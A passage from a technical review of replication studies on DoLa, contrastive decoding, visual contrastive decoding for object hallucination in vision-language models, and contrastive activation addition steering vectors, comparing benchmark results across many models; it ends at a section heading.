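The model's knowledge is the same in all three rows. Applying a softmax prevents the problem, because adding the same number to the score of every token in the vocabulary doesn't change the probabilities.

Da Silva and colleagues then reproduced the inflated result without any contrast between layers. They took Llama 7B's ordinary logits, shifted them so that none was negative, added 20 to each, and scored the answers without a softmax. MC2 rose from 41 to 62, matching their result for DoLa without a softmax. Adding to every logit favors longer answers, which can look like greater truthfulness on TruthfulQA because the right answer to a number of questions is also the longest.

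### The retest on ten models

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa, with the softmax restored, on ten models from seven families. For each model, they tried four ranges of candidate layers with α at 0.1, then tried six values of α from 0 to 0.9 with the best range. The table shows results for the setting with the highest MC1. Its last two columns show results without the softmax.

| Model | MC1: ordinary → DoLa | MC2: ordinary → DoLa | MC2: DoLa, no softmax | MC2: ordinary + 20, no softmax |
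|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 62 | 62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 62 | 62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 63 | 65 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 53 | 60 | 58 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 63 | 64 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 61 | 52 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 65 | 66 |
| Llama 2 70B | 35 → 34 | 52 → 54 | 47 | 62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 → 35 | 58 → 56 | 65 | 65 |
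| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 57 | 68 |

The paper's tables aren't fully consistent. For the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the ordinary scores differ by about two points between tables. For Qwen 2 7B, the ordinary scores in the detailed table are identical to a set of DoLa scores elsewhere in the paper. This looks like a copying error, so the figures above come from the main table.

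DoLa's gain on Llama 7B replicated almost exactly, with corrected scores within 0.2 points of those in Chuang and colleagues' appendix. Pythia gained more than Llama 7B on MC2. But four models hardly changed, and both Qwen models and Llama 3 70B got worse. On FACTOR, Llama 7B again improved, from 58% to 63%, while Pythia fell from 51% to 48% and the other eight models changed by at most one point.

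These failures count against Chuang and colleagues' view that the method could apply to any large language model. They found no benefit on a 335-million-parameter GPT-2 and suspected it was too small to store distinct knowledge in different layers, but every model in the retest is at least 20 times larger.

The steep fall for Qwen 2 72B comes partly from choosing settings by MC1, which favoured an α of 0.5. With α at 0.1, its MC2 was 60, slightly below the ordinary model's 63.

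Da Silva and colleagues chose the settings on the test questions themselves, which should have favored DoLa and makes the lack of gains more convincing. But their search was narrow. They chose the layer range with α at 0.1, and seven of the ten models then did best with α at 0, which switches the constraint off, so some untested combination of range and α may work better. Llama 7B's gain depended on α. At 0.1, the value Chuang and colleagues say they used, its MC1 was no better than without DoLa.

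The retest's constraint may also contain a mistake. As printed, the formula compares the early layer's probability with the threshold, whereas DoLa uses the final layer's. This may be a misprint, but if the code does the same, it discards many of the tokens whose probability rose most between the layers, the tokens DoLa is meant to promote. Either way, it can't affect the final scores of the seven models with α at 0, although it could have led to a poor choice of layer range.

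### Why early layers provide so little contrast

Da Silva and colleagues traced the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both stay low and then start to rise at the same layer. If an early layer gives two answers a probability of 0.001 each, and the final layer gives them 0.5 and 0.3, the ratios of final to early probability are 500 and 300, so the answers rank in the same order as without DoLa. The contrast can change the order only if the early layer gives the two answers different probabilities.

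This is a plausible explanation for the models that didn't improve. But Da Silva and colleagues describe the same pattern across their models, including Llama 7B and Pythia, so it can't explain why those two improved. They also checked whether a second stage of pretraining, common in newer models, caused the late rise. In OLMo, the one model with suitable checkpoints, the rise was already present early in the first stage.

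*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 trivia questions and measured the entropy of each prediction, which is low when the model is confident and highest when it spreads probability evenly over the vocabulary. Entropy averaged 1.37 for the full model and 11.75 for the early layers that DoLa selected. Those early layers were in effect guessing at random, because the highest possible entropy for this model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is 11.76, the natural logarithm of that number.

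That would explain both halves of the retest. If an early layer gives every one of V tokens the probability 1/V, DoLa's score becomes

log(q_N / (1/V)) = log q_N + log V

With a softmax, the constant log V cancels and DoLa gives the same probabilities as the ordinary model. Without the softmax, each token's score is higher by log V, which is the length error. The results for Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo fit this explanation well, since their MC2 scores are unchanged with the softmax and 15 to 22 points higher without it. Yu and colleagues measured entropy on only one model, so applying the explanation to the others is an inference.

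DoLa's selection rule makes the problem worse. It picks the layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, and when the final layer is confident, that prediction is often flat. Yu and colleagues found that DoLa often picks the earliest layer it can. Even in Chuang and colleagues' analysis of Llama 7B, the layer that differed most from the final one was layer 0, which comes before any processing, for 76% of ordinary tokens and 36% of tokens in names.

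Yu and colleagues' alternative, PruneCD, contrasts the model with a copy of itself that skips a few layers but still runs to the end. In their analysis, a copy that skipped eight layers shared 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model on average, compared with 0.43 for DoLa's early layers. PruneCD raised Llama 3.1 8B's MC2 from 58.6 to 61.7, while DoLa lowered it to 56.7. The PruneCD result comes from the team that invented the method, so it needs the same kind of retest.

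Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) report much better scores for DoLa in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, where it is the baseline for three new ways of choosing the layer. DoLa raised Mistral 7B's MC2 from 48.0 to 56.3, whereas Da Silva and colleagues had found no change. Sakai and colleagues followed the original evaluation protocol, so they may also have left out the softmax, but their score of 56.5 for Llama 7B matches neither of the original scores. On Mistral, DoLa and the three new methods all gave an MC2 of 56.3 or 56.4, as one would expect if the early layers were nearly interchangeable.

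Their paper appeared in July 2026 but uses models from 2023 and 2024. It also uses the older multiple-choice format, although the benchmark's creators had strongly recommended the newer one in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. The newest models in any of these DoLa tests are from the Llama 3.2 series, released in 2024.

### More answers, and more false ones

Multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of what a model writes. In Chuang and colleagues' headline result, the share of free answers to TruthfulQA that were both truthful and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points on all four Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues couldn't repeat this test because it relied on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI no longer offered. Yu and colleagues did test free answers, using DoLa as a baseline and tuning it on separate validation questions. The table combines two of Chuang and colleagues'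 results with the three from Yu and colleagues.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Untruthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 96.3 → 98.3 | 69.6 → 57.9 |
| Llama 33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 37.5 → 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.9 → 79.1 | 42.0 → 66.5 | 11.1 → 20.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 84.8 → 72.0 | 44.7 → 74.2 | 15.2 → 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 73.4 → 57.3 | 51.3 → 89.2 | 26.6 → 42.7 |

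The combined score improved for every model in the table, so by that measure the original finding held up on newer models. But while DoLa made Llama 7B more truthful, it raised the newer models' scores by making them answer questions they would otherwise have declined. Many of the extra answers were wrong, and for Llama 3.1 8B the share of false answers nearly doubled. Some users may accept more false answers in exchange for more answers overall, but a method for reducing false statements shouldn't increase them.

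A repetition penalty, rather than the contrast between layers, may be the cause. Chuang and colleagues added the penalty because DoLa sometimes repeated whole sentences, and Yu and colleagues did the same. The TruthfulQA prompt contains the phrase "I have no comment", so if the penalty covers words in the prompt, it would discourage that reply with or without DoLa. Chuang and colleagues tested the penalty separately on two reasoning benchmarks, where it helped DoLa and hurt ordinary decoding, but a fair test would also need ordinary decoding with the same penalty on TruthfulQA.

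The results on longer texts are worse. In *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared 14 decoding methods, using the best settings for each method on each task. Two of the 14 were variants of a method that some of them had helped develop. With the chat version of Llama 2 7B, DoLa lowered the share of correct facts in the model's text from 44.7% to 36.4% and its win rate on an early version of AlpacaEval from 76.4% to 55.4%. Shi and colleagues read the outputs and found that DoLa often failed to stop writing. They may have run it without the repetition penalty, which would make the comparison harsher on DoLa than its inventors would have chosen.

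DoLa may also work less well in languages other than English. Yu and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues on multilingual reasoning, which found that the early and final layers DoLa contrasts may favour different languages. The contrast would then partly reflect the choice of language instead of the facts.

### Two-model contrast helps with mathematics

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied two-model contrast to reasoning. They added a strength setting β and worked with logits:

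score = (1 + β) · expert logit − β · amateur logit

With β at 0.5 and a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur, the GSM8K score rose from 35.3 to 43.1 for Llama 30B and from 51.0 to 56.8 for Llama 65B. When the model took a majority vote over many sampled solutions, the plausibility constraint without the contrast brought no benefit, while the full method raised the 65B model's score from 68.0 to 74.0. So the improvement seems to come from the contrast.

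Chuang and colleagues had found the opposite when they used two-model contrast as a baseline for DoLa. The contrast lowered Llama 65B's GSM8K score from 51.2 to 44.0. Their amateur had 7 billion parameters, a size that O'Brien and Lewis found harmful, but smaller amateurs didn't fix the problem either. The strength of the contrast more likely explains the drop. Chuang and colleagues cite the original formula, which subtracts the amateur's log-probabilities in full. In O'Brien and Lewis's tests, Llama 65B scored 57.7 with the contrast strength β at 0.25 but only 44.6 with β at 1, well below its ordinary score.

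Shi and colleagues' test supports O'Brien and Lewis, at least for base models:

| Llama 2 model | Greedy | Two-model contrast | Beam search | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 13.9 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 15.4 |
| 13B | 28.8 | 33.4 | 29.6 | 28.6 |
| 70B | 57.4 | 63.9 | 59.4 | 61.3 |
| 7B Chat | 24.8 | 26.5 | 28.8 | 22.1 |
| 13B Chat | 34.6 | 36.6 | 39.7 | 33.1 |
| 70B Chat | 51.9 | 52.2 | 50.9 | 48.8 |

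Contrast was the best of the 14 methods for the 13B and 70B base models. On the smallest base model, it only equalled beam search, an old method that tracks several candidate texts at once and needs no second model. Its advantage over greedy decoding was much smaller for the chat models, which most people use. Shi and colleagues think this is because chat models' predictions are more confident, which leaves a decoding method less to change. On GSM8K, the entropy of the predictions was 1.05 for Llama 2 7B and 0.27 for its chat version. Two-model contrast also depends on tuning. When Shi and colleagues used one setting for all tasks, its average performance relative to the best results dropped by 9.4% on the 7B base model and 3.4% on the chat version.

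The method still does not reliably prevent false statements. O'Brien and Lewis found that it slightly worsened recall of facts, lowering Llama 65B's score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA from 72.2 to 69.9. When Shi and colleagues tested the factual accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat, the method raised the share of correct facts from 44.7% to 46.1%, but beam search reached 47.8%.

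## Does contrastive decoding reduce invented objects in image descriptions?

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture. Several methods try to prevent this by contrasting the model's prediction with one it makes under worse conditions, as DoLa contrasts a model's last layer with an earlier one. The original papers reported gains of several points, and later tests found similar gains. But most of the gain comes from less random decoding and from the models answering "Yes" more often. When the models write captions, the best-known methods do no better than greedy decoding.

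### Three ways to make a worse prediction

A vision-language model joins a language model to an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors called visual tokens. The language model reads these together with the user's text. One suspected cause of invented objects is that the language model relies on which things usually occur together and gives too little weight to the picture. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, added noise to a photo of a black banana. As the noise increased, "black" became less likely and the model favoured "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas.

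Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs the model twice for every token, once with the original picture and once with a noisy copy. It combines the two sets of logits with the formula O'Brien and Lewis used for mathematics, at a strength of 1, and adds the usual plausibility constraint with a threshold of one tenth. A word that depends on the picture should score lower when the picture is noisy, so subtracting the noisy copy's logits should favour it over words that are likely whatever the picture contains.

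Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) gives the second run a misleading instruction but leaves the picture intact. In self-introspective decoding (SID), the second run keeps only the visual tokens that receive the least attention after the early layers, with the picture and prompt unchanged. Nearly every test of these methods includes LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023. In *CONCOR*, a later comparison of such methods, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ICD with an instruction calling the model "a confused objects detector", and SID with 100 of LLaVA's 576 visual tokens.

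### POPE and CHAIR

POPE consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half name an object that is in the picture and half name one that isn't. The Random version uses absent objects drawn at random, the Popular version uses ones from a list of common objects, and the Adversarial version uses ones that often appear alongside the picture's real contents. Each version has 3,000 questions for each of three image collections, COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA. Accuracy gives equal weight to inventing an object (a wrong "Yes") and missing one (a wrong "No"), so it can rise while a model invents more objects.

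CHAIR scores whole captions. Software searches each caption for words that name any of 80 kinds of object and checks them against human annotations of the picture. CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one invented object, and CHAIR-I is the share of object mentions that are invented. If a caption mentions ten objects and two aren't in the picture, its CHAIR-I is 20%, and it counts in full towards CHAIR-S. Longer captions have more room for mistakes, so scores from papers with different prompts and length limits aren't comparable.

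A model can also improve its CHAIR score by naming fewer objects. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) examined four preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The best of them, RLAIF-V, lowered CHAIR-I from 14.4% to 3.4%, but the share of real objects it mentioned also fell, from 80.5% to 68.4%. For three of the four versions, making the original model stop writing earlier reproduced 58% to 86% of the improvement.

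### The gain depends on how random the baseline is

Leng and colleagues reported that VCD raised POPE accuracy by up to 5.8 points across three models. Their baseline was plain sampling, which is a poor way to answer a yes/no question, because a model that is 90% sure of the right answer will still give the wrong one a tenth of the time. Their supplement also includes other decoding settings for LLaVA-1.5 on the Random version of POPE with COCO pictures:

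| Decoding | Without VCD | With VCD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 tokens, temperature 1.5 | 79.3 | 87.0 | +7.7 |
| Plain sampling | 83.3 | 87.7 | +4.4 |
| Top 50 tokens | 83.0 | 87.5 | +4.5 |
| Most probable 90% | 84.9 | 87.8 | +2.9 |
| Top 50 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 85.2 | 87.9 | +2.8 |
| Greedy | 87.1 | 88.5 | +1.4 |

Leng and colleagues read this as evidence that VCD works with any decoding strategy. But the scores with VCD are nearly the same in every row, and the gain shrinks as the baseline becomes less random. Switching from plain sampling to greedy decoding gives 3.8 of the 4.4 points without VCD.

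Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, traced this to the plausibility constraint. When they asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether a picture contained a cell phone, it gave "No", the right answer, a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so sampling would be wrong 8.8% of the time. VCD's constraint discards any token less than one tenth as likely as the top one, which here means any token below 9.12%. That rules out "Yes", so regardless of the noisy picture, the model always answers "No", as it would under greedy decoding.

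When only two answers are possible, the constraint removes the less likely one if its probability is below one in eleven. Otherwise, either answer can still be sampled, so sampling with the constraint is only partly greedy.

Yin and colleagues then applied the constraint without any contrast to three models on the GQA pictures. Averaged over the models and the three versions of POPE, the constraint alone raised accuracy by 1.4 points over plain sampling. This was more than the full versions of SID (1.2) and ICD (0.9) achieved, and about 70% of VCD's gain (2.0). (Their text gives the constraint's gain as about 2.5 points, which is more than their table shows.) Greedy decoding did better still. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it scored 89.4, 84.0 and 80.9 on the three versions, while VCD with sampling scored 86.6, 78.7 and 76.4.

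### More "Yes" answers

The constraint alone has no effect on greedy decoding, so the 1.4-point gain in the last row of the table must involve the contrast. Yin and colleagues reproduced that result almost exactly, with accuracy rising from 87.1 to 88.6, but they also counted how many answers were "Yes". The correct share for these questions is 50%. It was 39.2% with greedy decoding, and VCD raised it to 46.4%. On the Adversarial version with GQA pictures, the share was already too high with greedy decoding, at 54.0%. VCD raised it to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0.

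The noisy picture explains why the answers shift towards "Yes". On the COCO questions, the model said "Yes" only 28.2% of the time when it saw just the noisy copy, apparently because it could no longer make out many of the objects. Subtracting a prediction that leans towards "No" moves the final answer towards "Yes". Noise mostly hides objects on POPE, although VCD assumes that it makes a model invent them.

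The original paper's own greedy test supports this. With VCD, the share of "Yes" answers that were right fell from 97.3% to 91.8%, while the share of real objects the model found rose from 76.3% to 84.6%. These figures imply that the model claimed to see 2.1% of the absent objects without VCD and 7.6% with it. Someone who wants to find every object might accept that, but VCD is meant to reduce false claims. InstructBLIP, another of the three models, did make fewer false claims with VCD, about 10% instead of 18%. But that comparison used sampling, so the constraint may have caused the improvement.

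To show how little a higher POPE score proves, Yin and colleagues built two methods that have nothing to do with seeing better. One adds a request to answer "Yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. These are the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on COCO pictures:

| POPE version | Greedy | VCD | SID | "Yes" prompt | Forced "Yes" |
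|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.1 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| Popular | 85.8 | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.2 | 87.3 |
| Adversarial | 83.6 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 83.7 | 83.6 |

Forcing "Yes" on close calls beat VCD on all three versions. On the A-OKVQA and GQA pictures, VCD lowered greedy accuracy in all twelve comparisons across two LLaVA models. Overshooting an even split of "Yes" and "No" answers doesn't explain some of these losses. On A-OKVQA's Random version, VCD moved the share of "Yes" answers closer to half, from 45.1% to 52.0%, but accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.8%. Forcing "Yes" brought the share to 51.3% and raised accuracy to 89.0%.

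Yin and colleagues conclude that the gains are entirely unrelated to reducing hallucination. Matching scores don't quite prove that, because two methods can reach the same accuracy by correcting different answers. To settle the question, researchers would need to look at which answers the contrast changes.

### Does the contrast target invented objects?

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines the questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes", out of all 9,000 COCO questions. About 3,450 of these answers were right, and in about 260 the model invented an object. A method that reduces hallucination should push the invented ones towards "No" and leave the correct ones unchanged.

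The AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen false "Yes" gets a stronger push towards "No" than a randomly chosen true "Yes". If the push had nothing to do with hallucination, the AUC would be 0.5. For VCD it was 0.523, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.55. VCD pushed 96.5% of the false "Yes" answers further towards "Yes".

ICD and SID did better, with AUCs of 0.639 and 0.691, but Bendre and colleagues give good reasons why this doesn't help much. SID pushed both true and false answers towards "Yes", though it pushed the false ones less. ICD's average push differed by only 0.11 between true and false answers, while the typical gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits was 3.16. They also note that whether an answer was false explained less than 3% of the variation in either method's push. That figure understates how well SID separates true answers from false ones, because only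 7% of the "Yes" answers were false, and such a rare feature can't explain much variation. SID's contrast seems to contain some information about which objects are present, but a general push towards "Yes" outweighs it.

A result near 0.5 could also mean that the test was too crude to detect anything. To check, Bendre and colleagues built an "oracle" correction that was selective by design. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations to estimate whether the object was in the picture, then pushed each answer towards "No" in proportion to the estimated chance that it wasn't. This correction scored an AUC of 0.885 on the same test. They also added a small selective push to VCD's real one and increased it until the test detected it. A push of 0.15 was enough, about 4% of VCD's average push of 3.64, so the test would have detected even a weak tendency to target invented objects.

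From layer 8 of 32 onwards, the probe could also detect whether an object was present, so the model has the information a good correction would need. But the run with the noisy picture retains much of this information, and the subtraction cancels a large part of it.

In a yes/no question, the contrast amounts to adding one number to the gap between the two logits. Bendre and colleagues replaced that number with a constant that was the same for every question and so didn't depend on the picture. The best constant gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, 85.0% for VCD and ICD, and 85.9% for SID. They chose the constant using the same questions they scored it on, but tuning one number on 9,000 questions can't inflate the result by much. In a second test, which needed no tuning, they replaced the number each method adds with that method's average. This raised VCD from 85.0%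 to 86.5% and SID from 85.9% to 86.4%, and lowered ICD by 0.1 points. Only the variation in the number from one question to the next could reflect the picture, and for VCD and SID that variation made the answers less accurate.

### Captions

A bias towards "Yes" can't improve a caption, so captions are a fairer test of whether contrastive decoding helps. Yin and colleagues found that it increased the rate of invented objects. Under greedy decoding, VCD raised CHAIR-S for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 21.6% to 25.4%, and SID raised it to 24.9%. CHAIR-I rose from 7.2% to 8.1% with VCD and to 7.5% with SID.

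Bendre and colleagues extended the comparison to two newer models, using 500 COCO pictures. Each cell gives CHAIR-S, then CHAIR-I, in percent, and lower is better. Every row but the first uses sampling.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 50.0 / 13.9 | 22.8 / 7.3 | 29.4 / 8.1 |
| Plain sampling | 57.4 / 17.3 | 31.2 / 10.4 | 33.5 / 9.1 |
| Constraint only | 53.4 / 16.3 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 29.7 / 8.4 |
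| VCD | 57.2 / 17.4 | 28.8 / 8.9 | 33.5 / 9.5 |
| SID | 51.8 / 15.0 | 29.6 / 9.9 | 33.2 / 9.3 |

Greedy decoding scored best on all three models. Using the constraint without the contrast beat VCD on all three and SID on two. With 500 captions, each CHAIR-S score has a margin of error of about four points, so the smaller gaps are unreliable on their own, but the ranking is much the same for every model.

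In a further control on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Bendre and colleagues kept the constraint but replaced the contrast with random Gaussian noise of the same average and spread. CHAIR-S was 51.4% with noise matched to VCD and 57.2% with VCD itself. For SID, it was 51.5% with matched noise and 51.8% with the original method. Random noise contains no information about the picture, so any benefit from either method presumably came from the constraint.

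They also found that all three methods boosted the invented objects in the finished captions more often than they suppressed them. However, boosted words are more likely to end up in the caption, which weakens this evidence. Among the ten most likely words at each step, whether or not they were chosen, the results were mixed. SID on LLaVA-1.5-7B behaved as intended, boosting 59% of the real objects and suppressing 61% of the invented ones.

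Bendre and colleagues analyze individual answers for only one model and one benchmark, and their caption table leaves out ICD. CHAIR can't detect invented objects outside its 80 categories. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 open questions about pictures, greedy decoding also beat plain sampling and the constraint, but those scores come from a single AI judge.

### Later variants against greedy decoding

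Researchers still recommend these methods. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, says recent studies have shown that contrastive decoding is effective against object hallucination. Some newer variants are better supported by evidence than VCD.

Shin (2026), in *BTS*, tested an existing variant that removes the picture from the second run, which gives a purer estimate of what the model would say from language alone. Shin chose the settings on separate questions and compared the results with greedy decoding. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy rose by 0.25 points on POPE's Random version, 0.63 on Popular and 0.92 on Adversarial. Only the Adversarial gain was statistically significant after correction for testing three versions. On that version, the number of invented objects fell from 141 to 125 and the number of missed ones barely changed, so the gain doesn't seem to come from a shift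 towards "Yes". Contrasting with a noisy picture instead lowered accuracy from 83.6 to 80.7 in the same test, although Shin used a different noise level from the VCD paper's.

The variant of contrastive decoding that removes the picture never scored below greedy decoding across three models and three versions of POPE. But on LLaVA-NeXT, all 69 answers that changed went from "No" to "Yes", the same suspicious pattern seen with VCD. In captions, the share of mentioned objects that were invented (CHAIR-I) rose from 25.7% to 28.2% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. This variant seems to bring a small real improvement on yes/no questions and none on descriptions.

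*CONCOR* is more favourable to some methods. Chen and colleagues showed models 2,000 pictures, each with a list of five objects, and asked which one was present. A general push towards "Yes" can't help with such a question. They then measured how often the contrast raised the present object's logit relative to the average of the other four. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it did so for 42% of the pictures with VCD, 75% with SID, 94% with ICD and 98% with AvisC, a newer method whose second run keeps only the visual tokens that draw unusually high attention. Accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2% with VCD but rose to 77.5% with ICD, 81.5% with SID and 83.1% with AvisC.

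SID and AvisC also raised accuracy on the three other models in this test. ICD did worse. On the 13-billion-parameter version of InstructBLIP, it favoured the right object for only 6% of the pictures, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%.

These results still don't show that SID or AvisC would beat greedy decoding, because Chen and colleagues used sampling as their baseline. A contrast that only strengthened the model's existing preferences would pass their test whenever the model already favoured the right object. It would also raise accuracy under sampling, by making a random wrong pick less likely, but it would change no answers under greedy decoding.

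The same gap affects their caption results. On AMBER, another caption benchmark, 46.4% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's sampled descriptions contained an invented object. SID lowered this rate to 39.0% and ICD to 40.2%, and neither made the model mention fewer real objects. VCD left the rate unchanged, and AvisC raised it to 48.0%. In Bendre and colleagues' test of the same model, SID also beat plain sampling, by 5.6 points on CHAIR-S, but greedy decoding scored better than SID.

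## Do steering vectors work on other prompts, behaviours and models?

Steering changes a model's activations before the model computes its token scores, whereas contrastive decoding changes the scores themselves. Later tests confirm that steering vectors usually move a model's average behaviour in the intended direction, including on newer models than those first tested. But a vector often moves about a third of individual answers the wrong way, and its success on two-option questions poorly predicts its effect on what the model writes freely.

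### How contrastive activation addition works

Most of these tests concern contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023 using Llama 2. CAA starts with questions that have two possible answers, A and B, only one of which matches the behaviour of interest, such as telling users what they want to hear. Researchers run the model twice on each question, once with each letter attached. They record the activations at that letter from one layer of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

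Let a(*x*, *y*⁺) be the activations for question *x* with the matching answer, and a(*x*, *y*⁻) the activations with the other one. The steering vector is the average difference over all *N* questions:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [a(*x*, *y*⁺) − a(*x*, *y*⁻)]

Subtraction removes whatever the two runs share, such as the topic of the question. Averaging then cancels much of what is specific to individual questions and leaves the difference that the pairs have in common. If the matching answer were always A, the average would also include the difference between the two letters, so researchers assign the letters at random.

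To steer the model on a new prompt, they add the vector at the same layer, multiplied by a strength λ:

new activations = a + λ*v*

Suppose the activations have only two components, and three pairs differ by (4, 1), (2, −3) and (3, 2). The steering vector is their average, (3, 0). With λ at 1, activations of (1, 5) become (4, 5). A negative λ should suppress the behaviour. With λ at −0.5, the original activations become (−0.5, 5).

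Inference-time intervention, which shifts activations in selected attention heads to make a model more truthful, also dates from 2023. The early papers on steering reported promising results for traits such as honesty, sycophancy and positive sentiment. They mostly tested a vector on prompts like the ones used to build it, and they reported average effects without showing how much the effects varied between inputs.

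### Averages hide answers that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied that variation by applying CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of questions. Most of the questions came from a collection written by a language model about a model's personality, opinions and potentially dangerous tendencies. For each question, they subtracted the other answer's logit from the matching answer's at seven steering strengths (λ) from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to these differences and called its slope the steerability. A slope of 2 means that raising λ by 1 increases the difference by 2.

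The slope varied widely within every set of questions, and some questions always had a negative slope, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer. In several sets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. Some of these sets split into two clusters, one with positive slopes and one with negative slopes.

The answer format explains part of the variation in how easily the model can be steered. Steering was easier when the matching answer was B in questions about accepting changes to its goals, and when it was A in questions about whether it identifies itself as a language model. "Yes" was generally an easier target than "No". These biases appeared even though Tan and colleagues had randomised the letters. Correcting for a model's initial preference for one letter doesn't remove them either, because it changes the starting gap between the answers but not how far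 steering moves that gap. The biases explained much of the variation in some question sets, but most of it remains unexplained in others.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, got similar results with Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. They tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with instructions or solved examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. All seven moved answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly best. Depending on the prompt type, 29% to 43% of answers moved in the opposite direction. Across question sets, that share ranged from 3% to 50%.

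A vector with no systematic effect would move about half of the answers the wrong way, so 50% means complete failure. The count gives equal weight to tiny and large shifts, though, and a shift in the logits may not change which answer the model picks. The effects were quite strong for the six most steerable behaviours in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments. Steering widened the average gap by 2.12 to 3.15, depending on the prompt type, and moved 9.5% to 22.5% of the answers the wrong way. A change of 2.12 multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about eight.

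The two teams' results are not fully independent, because their experiments share a model and most of their questions, and Braun and Tan had earlier co-written a critical article on steering vectors. But none of these researchers invented CAA, and neither paper promotes a rival method.

### Changed prompts and other models

Tan and colleagues tested whether steering vectors still work when the rest of the prompt changes. They built vectors from ordinary prompts and applied them when the user's message also encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They also built vectors using a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives the model) that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, then tested them with a user message that did the opposite. Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompts were usually easy to steer under the changed ones (the rank correlation was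 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the effects were weaker on average.

Steering vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. The correlation was weak, but it suggests a practical difficulty, because people mainly want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't already show.

Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 under the original prompts and 0.59 under changed ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But they compared only two models, and the correlation may partly reflect the quality of the questions, since badly written questions would produce a poor vector in any model.

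Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) is the broadest successful replication of CAA. Raj tested seven of the behaviours used in earlier CAA work, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Raj chose the layer and steering strength using separate validation questions, limiting how much general ability the model could lose, and then tested these settings unchanged on new questions.

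Across 109 settings, steering changed the probability of the matching answer in the intended direction by an average of 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the new ones. The settings also ranked almost identically on both sets (correlation 0.945). The gain therefore did not come from tuning on the questions used to measure it. Like the original results, these are averages over many questions, so a large minority of answers could still have moved the wrong way.

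Steering carries over to other models better than the published settings do. The best layers were 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1, and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. Someone who steered Qwen2.5 at the layer that worked best in Llama 2 might wrongly conclude that steering doesn't work in Qwen2.5.

Raj also tested whether sycophancy vectors work on another subject, applying vectors made from questions about language technology to political questions and vice versa. Answers moved the right way in 14 of 16 combinations of model, subject and steering direction, and nine of those effects were statistically distinguishable from zero. Among the nine combinations with a clear effect on the vectors' original subject, the median kept 46.5% of that effect on the other subject. The hallucination vectors did better on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, where seven of eight moved answers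 the right way and all seven effects were clear.

### From two options to free text

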